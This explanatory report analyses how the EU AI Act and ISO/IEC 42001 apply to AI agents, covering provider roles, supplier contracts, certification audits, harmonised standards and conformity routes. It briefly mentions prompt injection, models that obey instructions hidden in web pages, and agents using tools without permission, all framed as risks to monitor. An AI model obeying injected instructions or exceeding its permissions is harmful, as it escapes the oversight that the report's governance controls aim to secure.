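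- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. Suppose the software company assessed the loan agent as a tool that makes recommendations to loan officers, and the bank then connects it to the lending system so that it can reject applicants alone. The original assessment did not plan for this, and the change affects human oversight, so the bank probably becomes the provider.
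- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. A school does this if it buys a general office agent and has it mark exams.

The third way is the easiest to trigger by accident, because it may require no programming. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) writes that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk area would likely count as changing its purpose. The school would then need a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for the agent, even though it has never seen the agent's inner workings.

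The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still help the new provider. The July 2026 amendment specified that it must supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, explain the agent's known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing.

But the duty to help does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its agent was not to be changed into a high-risk system. Many providers of general-purpose agents will specify this to keep their own systems out of the high-risk category. The school would then carry all the provider duties without any right to the original provider's help. That is harsh on the school, but a vendor that genuinely ruled out exam marking should arguably not have to support it. For most schools, the only realistic option is to stop using the agent for exams.

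### Suppliers of tools and data

The software company is responsible for the whole loan agent, including parts it did not make. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for that system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For the credit-history service, it might cover how often the data company updates its records, how it announces changes to the interface, and who keeps the logs.

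Suppliers that make tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written agreement requirement, unless they supply a GPAI model. A builder that uses an open-source GPAI model in a high-risk agent therefore needs a written agreement with the model's developer, though it may have downloaded the model without ever dealing with them. This applies even if the model has no systemic risk, in which case the developer may owe builders no documentation under Article 53. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for supplier contracts, but these would not help a builder whose supplier does not reply.

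Agents cause a further difficulty when they choose services while running. On a literal reading, the provider would need an agreement with every company whose service the agent calls. Schnurr gives the example of a web search service. The search company may not know that its service is part of a high-risk system, because the agent connects to it only at runtime, so the provider will struggle to get a signed agreement. The open-source exemption does not apply just because the service is free of charge.

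Schnurr proposes a narrower reading, in which a supplier would have duties only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Information from further up the chain would pass from one contractual partner to the next. A supplier could also exclude high-risk uses in its terms, as long as its marketing did not contradict them. Recital 88 gives this reading some support, since it refers to components "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". The reading is also convenient for large technology suppliers, and Apple and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, although they are not responsible for its conclusions.

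Schnurr's reading would relieve the search company but not the software company. If a bad search result leads the agent to misjudge an applicant, the agent still has to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements, and its provider has nobody to ask for information. A provider of a high-risk agent is therefore safer if it limits the agent to a fixed list of tools from suppliers that have signed an agreement. This makes the agent less flexible, but that is a reasonable trade-off when it helps decide who gets a loan.

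### Roles and suppliers under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 covers the same relationships from one organisation's perspective. Under the controls in Annex A, the organisation defines and allocates roles and responsibilities for AI (A.3.2) and sets up a process for reporting concerns (A.3.3). It also allocates responsibilities among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties (A.10.2), checks that what it buys fits its approach to responsible AI (A.10.3), and takes its customers' expectations and needs into account (A.10.4).

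These controls are broader than Article 25(4) because they can apply to any agent. An accounts department could use A.10.2 to agree with the software company on who investigates a mistaken payment, though the Act does not require this for an invoice agent. The controls can also cover open-source tools, which the Act mostly exempts. But an organisation may leave the controls out if it justifies doing so, and the standard does not bind a supplier that has not agreed to anything.

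The standard lets the bank and the software company decide who does what, but under the Act their roles follow mainly from what they do. If the bank substantially modifies the loan agent, it can become the provider even if a responsibility chart names the software company as the responsible party. Companies that apply both should establish their legal roles first, then use A.3 and A.10 to assign the resulting tasks to particular people.

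A.3.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice of roles to the organisation, but model developers that signed the GPAI Code face stricter requirements. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

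### Chains of agents

Suppose the loan agent consists of an orchestrator that plans the work and three sub-agents that read documents, score the applicant and draft the reply. The Act has no rule for deciding whether this is one AI system or four, and the best answer depends on the purpose of the count.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the four agents count as one system for the high-risk classification. If the software company built all four and sells them as one product, it is also the system's only provider. The agents would still be one AI system if they ran on four different GPAI models, though each model would have its own provider with duties under Article 53.

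If the software company bought the scoring agent from a specialist that also sells it separately, the scoring agent is both a component of the larger system and an AI system with its own provider. Because scoring consumers is a high-risk use, the specialist has the full provider duties for its own product, and Article 25(4) requires an agreement between the two companies. The software company remains responsible for how the four agents work together.

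Agents with different owners are harder to fit into the Act. For example, an applicant's personal finance agent might send documents to a bank's loan agent and negotiate the interest rate. Neither company supplies the other, so Article 25(4) does not require an agreement between them. The two agents also pursue opposing interests, so they are unlikely to count as one system. Each provider has to comply for its own agent, and nobody is responsible for the pair. Nugteren points out that Article 72(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse interactions with other systems, but each provider sees only its own side and has no established way to share its findings.

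Nugteren cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt as evidence that harm can arise from interaction alone. Two language models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, against less than 3% when each worked alone. The experiment concerned people who deliberately combine models to misuse them, so it provides little evidence of how often independent agents cause harm by accident. A closer example is the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs with different owners reacted to one another and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no single program malfunctioned. The crash shows why checking each system separately may not be enough, though the programs were not modern AI agents.

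Nugteren proposes that agents carry verifiable identifiers, that model developers state when they have not tested a model alongside other agents, and that builders and deployers take the main responsibility for testing in their own settings. The Act does not expressly require any of this. Until it does, the bank can protect itself by limiting what the loan agent may agree to with another agent.

### Do agents widen the information gap?

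Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between companies in the chain. The model developer knows the model best, while the builder and the business know best how they will use it. Some risks appear only when a builder combines the model with particular tools and an environment, so the developer cannot describe them in advance. The companies therefore have to keep refining their risk management after the agent is in use.

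The documentation duties confirm part of this argument. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum that a developer must tell builders, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, training data, and how it can interact with outside software. That last item is useful for an agent, but the list does not include evaluation results, which the developer has to give only to authorities, and only on request. If a developer's tests show that a model often obeys instructions hidden in web pages, nothing on the list expressly requires the developer to warn the software company.

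The documentation must also give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which narrows the gap. A serious weakness in tool use should count as a limitation. If the developer has signed the Code, a builder can also request more information by explaining why it needs it. Freshfields reports that the developer must normally respond within 14 days. These requests work for weaknesses the developer already knows about, if the builder thinks to ask.

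Gardhouse and colleagues are right that better documentation cannot supply what nobody knows yet, such as how the model will react to an unusual answer from the credit-history service. The software company has to find that out by testing the finished agent, and the developer may not learn the results. The bank must report certain problems to the software company, but Article 53 does not require the software company to pass them on to the developer. Developers that signed the Code's safety chapter do have to monitor their models after release and collect user feedback, which partly makes up for this.

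The gap is widest for agents that are not high-risk. The company that builds the invoice agent is entitled to documentation from most model developers, but the Act does not require the company to share any of it with the accounts department. If the department wants to know the agent's weaknesses before trusting the agent with payments, it has to ask for that information in the contract.

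## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require for agents?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide how it will govern its agents, record those decisions, carry them out and check whether they work. It has no high-risk category, so its requirements apply to both the invoice agent and the bank's loan agent, though an organisation may apply them more lightly where the risk is low. The standard sets almost no limits on what an agent may do, so the organisation has to set them.

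Published guides are unreliable on the details. GSDC's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Primer*, from a training organisation, gives the number of controls in Annex A as 37, while the compliance company Bastion gives 39. Mohandas correctly gives 38. The full text confirms this count in *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which is the international standard as adopted without changes by the Bureau of Indian Standards.

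Suppose the company that uses the invoice agent wants a certificate. It has to work through clauses 4 to 10.

### Scope, policy and accountable people

Under clause 4, the company determines its role for each AI system it develops, provides or uses. It is a customer for the invoice agent, but would be a producer for a second agent if its IT staff built one. It also identifies the interested parties, such as suppliers waiting for payment and the staff who handle disputes, and decides which of their requirements the management system will address.

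The company then sets the scope of the management system, which may be the whole business or one department. This choice affects who is accountable, because if the scope covers only part of an organisation, ISO defines "top management" as the people who direct that part. A company that limits the scope to its accounts department can therefore leave its board out of the management system.

Agents that staff set up themselves are a problem at this stage. Suppose a clerk connects a free agent to her mailbox to chase late credit notes. The agent reads contracts and writes to suppliers in the company's name, but nobody has assessed it. Clause 4 covers the AI systems an organisation uses, with no exception for those that bypassed purchasing, but clauses 4 to 10 do not require the company to search for such systems or list its agents. The guidance in Annex B suggests required approvals and approved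 sources, which help only if the clerk asks for approval. The company would do better to check which outside applications have access to its mailboxes, and to make approval quick enough that staff have little reason to avoid it.

Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy that commits the company to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Management must also assign responsibilities, but the clause names only two: making sure that the management system conforms to the standard, and reporting on its performance.

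A company with agents needs a named owner for each agent and an automation boundary, the line between actions an agent may take alone and those that need a person's approval. The clause requires neither. For example, the company's policy could let the invoice agent pay matching invoices of up to €5,000, but require a manager's approval for larger payments and for any payment to a new bank account. The head of accounts payable could own the agent and have the authority to switch it off. Annex B also recommends a process for exceptions to the policy, which would be useful when staff want to raise the limit at the end of the financial year.

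### Planning and the statement of applicability

Under clause 6, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and uses them to assess the agent's risks and decide how to treat them. The clause does not require the company to consider how independently the agent acts. "Level of automation" appears as a possible source of risk only in Annex C, which is informative, meaning the company may ignore it. By contrast, clause 4 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue.

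This planning results in the statement of applicability, in which the company justifies the controls it includes and those it leaves out. The company first determines which controls its risk treatment needs, including any it designs itself, and then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary ones. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risks.

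Three entries for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Control | Decision | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| A.9.4: use the system according to its intended uses and documentation | Included | The agent can also edit supplier records and answer emails, but its provider tested it only for matching and paying invoices |
| A.7.2: manage the data used to develop AI systems | Excluded | The company buys the agent and does not develop or train it |
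| Company's own control: the owner approves every new tool before anyone connects it | Included | A new tool can give the agent new powers, and Annex A has no control specifically for this |

The exclusion is valid only while the facts behind it are true. If the company later trains the agent on its old invoices, it has to include A.7.2. The company would also be wrong to exclude all the data controls for the same reason. A.7.4 covers the quality of data used to operate a system, and the agent will pay the wrong amounts if the purchase orders are out of date.

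Annex A's control on "tooling resources", A.4.4, does not replace the company's own control. The guidance for A.4.4 covers the tools people use to build AI, such as algorithms, machine learning models and evaluation methods, not tools like the agent's mailbox and payment system. The list in the guidance is open-ended, so the company may document the agent's tools under A.4.4, but documenting them does not mean they have been approved.

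The standard gives two examples of acceptable reasons for leaving a control out: the risk assessment does not show a need for it, or external requirements do not make it necessary. Cost alone is not one of these examples. The company has more freedom with the guidance in Annex B, which it can depart from without giving a justification.

### Resources and operation

Clause 7 requires the company to provide resources and to make sure the people whose work affects its AI performance are competent. The competence requirement applies to the clerk who reviews flagged invoices, but not to the agent, even if the agent has taken over most of the clerk's work. The company can check the agent's abilities through A.6.2.4, the control on verification and validation.

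The company must document the scope, the policy and the results of risk assessments, among other things. It decides what other documents the management system needs. For an agent, the most important are its written instructions, the list of its tools, and its permissions and spending limits. If the company includes them, clause 7.5 requires it to review and approve them and to control changes, for example by numbering versions. If the company leaves them out, an employee could change one sentence of the instructions, and so change how the agent handles every invoice, without leaving a record.

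Clause 8 requires the company to control planned changes and the relevant services it buys, and to review the consequences of unintended changes. It must repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals, or when significant changes "are proposed or occur".

The wording for impact assessments is slightly different. The company must repeat them at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed to occur". Suppose the model developer updates the model behind the invoice agent, and the agent starts to hold back far more payments to small suppliers. Nobody at the company proposed this change, so clause 8, read literally, requires a new risk assessment but no new assessment of the impact on those suppliers until the next planned date. The difference in wording may be a drafting accident, and a careful company will repeat both assessments.

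The standard does not define a significant change. Agent providers frequently add tools and features, so the company should define the term in advance. It could treat read-only access to another product catalogue as minor, but the ability to edit suppliers' bank details as significant. Without such a rule, the person who wants the new tool will probably decide whether it needs an assessment.

### Monitoring, audit and correction

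Under clause 9, the company chooses what to measure, how and when. The guidance on monitoring in Annex B best fits systems that produce one kind of output. It recommends basing performance criteria on the task, such as classification, ranking or clustering, and gives the example of the F1 score, a single number that reflects both false alarms and missed cases. An F1 score could measure how well the invoice agent spots invoices that do not match their orders, but it would not show that the agent had emailed the wrong supplier or searched a mailbox it had no reason to open.

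The guidance also gives a narrow account of why a system's performance changes. It mentions continuous learning and changes in the data, and suggests retraining as a possible remedy. An agent's performance can also change because it has stored new memories or gained a new tool, and retraining the model may not fix problems caused by either. The guidance's examples of AI-specific security threats are data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion. They omit prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

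These are weaknesses in the guidance more than in the requirements. The guidance's examples are not exhaustive, and they also include measuring how often a system achieves its task. A company can meet clause 9 with measures suited to agents, such as the share of payments that managers later reverse or the number of times the agent tries to use a tool without permission. But the clause does not require such measures, so a company that tracks only the F1 score may also meet it.

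The company must carry out internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals. The standard does not set a minimum frequency, but the company must consider the importance of each process and the results of earlier audits. That is a good reason to schedule more frequent audits for an agent that moves money than for one that summarises meetings. The auditors must be impartial, which in practice rules out the agent's owner. Top management then reviews the results, including trends in monitoring and in failures to meet requirements.

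Clause 10 covers these failures, which the standard calls nonconformities. Suppose the agent pays an invoice twice because someone connected a new purchasing database without the owner's approval. The company has to recover the money and find out why the person bypassed the approval step. It must also check whether the same thing has happened with other agents, take any action needed and later review whether it worked.

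A nonconformity is a failure to fulfil a requirement, and the company sets many of the requirements itself. If it has accepted that the agent will get one payment in a thousand wrong, a single mistaken payment may be within that limit and so not a nonconformity. A company that sets looser limits will have fewer nonconformities to correct.

### How certification works

The rules for certification audits come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. India's accreditation body, NABCB, includes clauses from both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist it uses to assess certifiers.

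In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, including its policy and risk assessment, and decide whether the company is ready for the full audit. In stage 2, they check whether the company has implemented the system and follows its own policies and procedures. The company must correct any major nonconformity before it can receive the certificate. For minor ones, an accepted plan to correct them is enough, so a newly certified company may still have known weaknesses.

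The auditors work from samples. They interview people, observe work and review records. For the invoice agent, they might interview its owner, watch a clerk deal with a flagged invoice and check whether the owner approved five of the year's forty tool changes. If all five are in order, the auditors may conclude that the procedure works, even if the owner never saw one of the other 35. Certifiers must tell the client that sampling makes the result uncertain, and the audit report must include a disclaimer about this. Checking the approvals also does not show how the agent would react to a forged invoice. The company needs to test the agent to find that out.

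The certification cycle lasts three years, with surveillance audits in the first two years and a recertification audit in the third. The first surveillance audit must take place within twelve months of the certification decision. Surveillance audits do not have to cover the whole management system. If the company receives its certificate on 1 March and gives the agent access to a new payment system on 1 April, eleven months may pass before an outside auditor can review the change.

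A certified company must tell its certifier without delay about anything that may affect its management system's ability to meet the standard, including major changes to its processes. Adding a tool changes the agent but usually not the management system, so the company will rarely have to report it. Between audits, the main check on such changes is the company's own change procedure. This is reasonable for a management standard, since no outside auditor could review every update, but the auditors may not have seen the version of the agent that customers are using.

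ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) sets requirements for auditors. Each auditor needs 24 hours of relevant training and at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Together, the auditors must be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. To keep audits independent, the certifier may not advise its clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits.

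None of these requirements mentions experience with agents. The certifier must match the team's expertise to the client's technology and its use, and the examples of technology include computer vision and language processing. An expert in language processing may know little about how an agent's tools and permissions work. Audit leaders may also be new to AI management systems, because during a transition period of up to two years after publication in 2025, they may count three information security audits in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. A company with many agents should ask who will be on the team before it chooses a certifier.

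### What a certificate covers

The scope of a company's certificate matters more to a buyer than whether the company has one. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the statement of applicability defines that scope, and the certificate must name the version of the statement it is based on. The scope must include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The company must also address connections to services outside the scope and include them in its risk assessment. If the certificate covers the invoice agent, the company cannot ignore the payment system just because another department runs it.

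According to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* from Genesys, which sells customer-service software and AI agents, the company's certification demonstrates that it applies the standard's principles and controls "to ensure responsible development and use of AI systems". The document gives the territorial relevance as "Global", which refers to where the certification applies and not to which products it includes. Like any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, this one concerns the company's management of AI and not its individual agents. A customer who wants to know whether a particular agent falls within the certificate's scope needs the scope wording on the certificate and the matching version of the statement of applicability.

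A certificate may also cover only some of a company's roles. A software company's certificate might cover the development of its agents but not the agents that its own accounts department uses. If it covers only the agents the company uses, customers can learn little from it about the product they are buying. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit programme to identify the client's roles, so the company should be able to say which ones its certificate covers.

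ISO/IEC 42001 certificates must state that they do not authorise labelling products, processes or services. A provider may advertise that its management system is certified, but may not label the agent "ISO/IEC 42001 certified". A mark for the agent would require a separate product certification scheme, which can reuse the management system certificate to avoid duplicate checks. Certification is also not an audit of legal compliance.

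### Guidance written for agents

ISO/IEC 42001 expressly lets organisations combine it with other frameworks and take additional controls from existing sources. Several organisations have published material on agents that a company can use this way.

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. It builds on a general AI framework from 2020. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the new framework is voluntary and covers agents that an organisation builds or buys. Organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

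Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the framework's four steps:

- Assess the risks and set limits on the agent's powers.
- Make people accountable at critical points.
- Apply technical controls throughout the agent's life cycle.
- Help users act responsibly through transparency and training.

The last three steps correspond to ISO/IEC 42001's provisions on roles, life-cycle controls, competence and information for users. The first step's limit on powers adds the most, because no control in Annex A expressly requires one. A European company could include such a limit in its statement of applicability as its own control. ISO/IEC 42006 allows auditors to extend their criteria to controls beyond Annex A, so the company could also ask its certifier to examine that control.

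Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have written a risk-management profile for agentic AI that builds on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The profile is most useful for clause 6, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires a risk assessment process but doesn't give specific guidance on how to design one. Neither the Singapore framework nor the Berkeley profile is part of the ISO standard, so a company can be certified without using either.

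ISO/IEC 42001 takes many of its terms from ISO/IEC 22989, which defines an AI agent broadly, as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. Much simpler software than the invoice agent would fit that definition. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee responsible for AI standards, has been preparing an amendment to ISO/IEC 22989. A new definition would not automatically become part of ISO/IEC 42001, because ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition by date and its own rule is that only the cited edition of a dated reference applies. A clearer definition would help companies decide which of their systems to treat as agents, but SC 42 would still have to revise ISO/IEC 42001 to add requirements for agents.

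## Does ISO/IEC 42001 certification show compliance with the AI Act?

ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not show compliance with the AI Act. A certificate shows that an outside auditor found a company's AI management system in line with the standard, and the Act gives that finding no legal effect. If the software company that sells the loan agent is certified, it must still show that the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems and that the company's quality management system meets Article 17. The work it did for the certificate will help with the quality management system, which overlaps with the AI management system, but will help much less with the requirements for the agent.

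### How a standard gains legal effect

Article 40 of the Act creates the presumption of conformity. If a high-risk AI system follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still prove otherwise, but the provider does not have to make its own case that, for example, its logs are detailed enough. Following a standard on logging creates no presumption that the system meets the accuracy requirements.

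In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission described how a standard becomes harmonised. The Commission first asks one or more of three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write the standard. It then reviews the result and, if the review is positive, adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, confirms that standards for the AI Act give a presumption of conformity only after their references are published there.

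ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, although CEN has approved the text as a European standard. According to the European Parliament's research service, the only harmonised standard for the Act as of 21 October 2026 was EN 18286. A company that fully follows ISO/IEC 42001 therefore still has to prove that its agent complies with the Act.

### Article 17 and the standard compared

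Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a documented quality management system to ensure that they comply with the Act. The article does not apply to deployers, so the bank does not need such a system to use the loan agent. If the bank built its own loan agent, it would be a provider, but it could meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules of financial services law. It would still need the same procedures as any other provider for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

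The article lists thirteen elements, lettered (a) to (m). The table compares them with ISO/IEC 42001.

| Article 17 element | In ISO/IEC 42001? | Closest match, and what it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Design, development and testing (b, c, d) | Covered | Annex A controls on the system life cycle |
| Data management (f) | Covered | Annex A controls on data |
| Record-keeping (k) | Covered | Clause 7.5 on documented information |
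| Accountability of management and staff (m) | Covered | Clause 5 and control A.3.2 |
| Strategy for regulatory compliance (a) | Partly | Change control and a commitment to meet applicable requirements, but no conformity assessment |
| Risk management under Article 9 (g) | Partly | Risk and impact assessments, but the company sets the criteria |
| Monitoring after release (h) | Partly | Monitoring of systems in operation, but not the plan that Article 72 requires |
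| Reporting serious incidents (i) | Partly | A plan for telling users about incidents, but no legal deadlines for telling authorities |
| Communication with authorities and others (j) | Partly | A general duty to decide what to communicate and to whom |
| Resources, including security of supply (l) | Partly | Resources and supplier controls, but no express measures for security of supply |
| Technical specifications (e) | Missing | No list of the harmonised standards applied, or of other ways to meet the Act's requirements |

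"Covered" overstates the overlap, because most of these matches depend on Annex A controls, which a company may leave out if it justifies the omission. Article 17 requires a provider to have all thirteen elements, although a small provider may implement them on a smaller scale.

Most of the partial matches occur because ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations anywhere in the world, so it does not contain the EU's procedures and deadlines. A certified company can add them to its management system without much difficulty. For instance, the software company could add a list of the authorities it must notify, with the time limits, to its plan for telling customers about incidents.

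The larger gap is in Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the agent itself. A management system only makes it more likely that the agent will meet them. If the loan agent keeps no usable logs, it fails Article 12, even if every procedure at the software company is in order.

### Risk to the organisation and risk to other people

Nannini and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, while the Act protects people outside it. If that were entirely true, even a complete match between the standard and Article 17 would be misleading, because the same procedures would serve different purposes.

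The contrast is too strong as a description of what ISO/IEC 42001 makes a company examine. Clause 6 requires the company to assess the consequences an AI system may have for individuals, groups and societies, and to consider the results in its risk assessment. The risk assessment itself also covers consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation. A certified bank that looked only at its own losses from bad loans would not conform to the standard.

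The standard and the Act differ more clearly in what they require after the assessment. Suppose the software company finds that the loan agent rejects recent immigrants more often than other applicants with the same income and debts. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it must document this finding and take it into account, but its managers may accept the risk if it meets the company's own criteria. Under Article 9 of the Act, the company must design the agent to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable given those interests. A market surveillance authority can disagree with the company's judgement and order it to correct the agent or take it off the market.

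The standard therefore requires a company to consider harm to outsiders but sets no minimum level of protection for them. A company with strict criteria may protect applicants as well as the Act requires. But if a company correctly applies lenient criteria, clause 6 gives an auditor no ground to refuse the certificate just because the Act requires more.

### The claim that the standard covers 70 to 80%

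The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says ISO/IEC 42001 supplies 70 to 80% of the organisational foundation for compliance with the Act. This figure depends on judgements about what to count in the two texts and how to score a partial match.

The table above shows how much depends on that decision. ISO/IEC 42001 covers six of the thirteen elements, partly covers six others and does not cover one. If only full matches count, the result is 46%. If a partial match counts as half, it is 69%, just below the Alliance's range. If any overlap counts, it is 92%. All three calculations give each element the same weight, although a procedure for communicating with customers takes far less work than a risk management system.

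The figure is a plausible but unmeasured estimate of roughly how much a certified provider can reuse, and it covers only the organisational foundation. A vendor that shortens it to "80% compliant with the AI Act" leaves out the requirements for the agent itself, which are usually harder to meet.

### EN 18286 and the standards still missing

CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286, called prEN 18286 while it was a draft, specifically for Article 17. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), published on 30 July, already called it a harmonised standard. The Commission published its reference in the Official Journal only in October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

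EN 18286 gives providers of AI systems in any sector requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system. A company that knows ISO/IEC 42001 will recognise some of its terms. The draft for public comment, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines management system terms in one group and AI Act terms in another.

It is less clear whether EN 18286 gives a full presumption of conformity with Article 17. When the European Commission revised its request for the standards in 2025, it tied the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system. Article 17, in a different section of the Act, places a duty on the company. However, a recital in the EU's July 2026 amendment mentions standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations", which could include Article 17. CEN-CENELEC only promise companies "a clearer route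 to demonstrate conformity". This uncertainty may matter little in practice, because an authority would find it hard to fault a quality management system that properly follows a standard the Commission has reviewed and cited.

In any case, EN 18286 does not cover everything a provider needs. Article 17 requires the provider to have a risk management system, for example, but Article 9 determines what that system must achieve. Other standards are meant to fill in this technical content. Nannini and colleagues match the drafts to the Act as follows:

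- prEN 18228 covers risk management under Article 9.
- prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight under Articles 12 to 14.
- prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness, which are part of Article 15.
- prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity, which is also part of Article 15.

Two further drafts cover dataset quality (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283). EN 18286 can help the software company set out who approves a test of the loan agent and how they record it. But the company will need prEN 18229-2 for how to measure and report the agent's accuracy.

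All of these drafts are late. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. It then extended the deadline to August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. In October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), their technical boards adopted exceptional measures that allowed the six most delayed drafts to be published after a positive vote at the public enquiry stage, without the usual further vote. The new target was the last quarter of 2026. On 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's research service reported that every standard except EN 18286 was still in development. The four drafts listed above therefore had no legal effect at that point.

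The developers of GPAI models are further behind. By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for them.

The drafts should suit agents somewhat better than ISO/IEC 42001 does. According to Nannini and colleagues, prEN 18228 requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they identify its risks. ISO/IEC 42001 mentions these properties only in an optional annex. But the drafts do not treat agents as a separate category. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

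CEN and CENELEC also plan an overview of how all these standards fit together. It will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards are developed. Her concern is reasonable because private bodies are writing texts that will largely determine what counts as adequate oversight or accuracy in practice. Faster procedures make openness more important, because critics have fewer chances to object before publication.

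Providers do not have to wait for the harmonised standards, because the standards are voluntary and the text of Articles 9 to 15 is already final. A provider can design its agent from the articles, using the draft standards and ISO/IEC 42001 where they help, and explain its choices in the technical documentation. It then bears the risk that the published standards will be stricter than it expected.

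### The two conformity assessment routes

For the uses in Annex III, Article 43 contains two routes for the conformity assessment that a provider must complete before release.

The first is internal control, in which the provider checks its own work without an outside body. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks from the technical documentation whether the agent meets the requirements, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring after release match the documentation.

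The second route involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for this work. The notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, may ask for further tests, and carries out periodic audits afterwards. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can take this role only if a member state has designated it as a notified body, and the certificate does not replace either assessment.

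The provider's route depends on the use:

| Use in Annex III | Route |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice | Internal control |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications for the system requirements | Provider's choice of internal control or a notified body |
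| Biometrics in other cases | Notified body |

Most high-risk agents, including the loan agent and any agent that ranks job applicants, will therefore go through internal control. The delayed standards matter more for biometrics, which include emotion recognition. The provider of an agent that infers anger from customers' voices cannot choose internal control until the standards for Articles 9 to 15 are available or the Commission adopts common specifications in their place. EN 18286 does not change this, because it covers the company's quality management system, not the requirements for the agent.

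Providers of agents in regulated products follow the procedure in the relevant product law. The July 2026 amendment confirmed that this applies even if the agent also has an Annex III use. For example, deciding which emergency patients a hospital treats first is an Annex III use. If an agent that does this is also high-risk as a medical device, its provider follows the procedure for medical devices. The provider can include the Article 17 elements in the quality management system it already needs under medical device law.

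Notified bodies that already assess such products may also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties for these products begin. To continue after that, they will need a designation under the AI Act, which they can apply for at any time.

If the AI Office supervises a system that needs an outside assessment, the amendment also makes the Commission responsible for that assessment. This could affect a model developer that builds an emotion-recognition agent on its own model.

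### Simplified quality systems for smaller firms

Many companies that build agents are small, and a full quality management system is a heavy burden for them. Article 63 originally gave only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, a simplified way to comply with parts of Article 17. The European Union extended this option to all small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups. To qualify, a company must have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The recital on this change does not mention small mid-cap companies, the next size up, so they probably still need the full system.

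The simplification applies to certain elements of the quality management system, which Commission guidelines are to specify. It does not relax the requirements for the agent. A loan agent from a company with twelve employees must be as accurate and secure as one from a large software company, and the smaller company must still report serious incidents.

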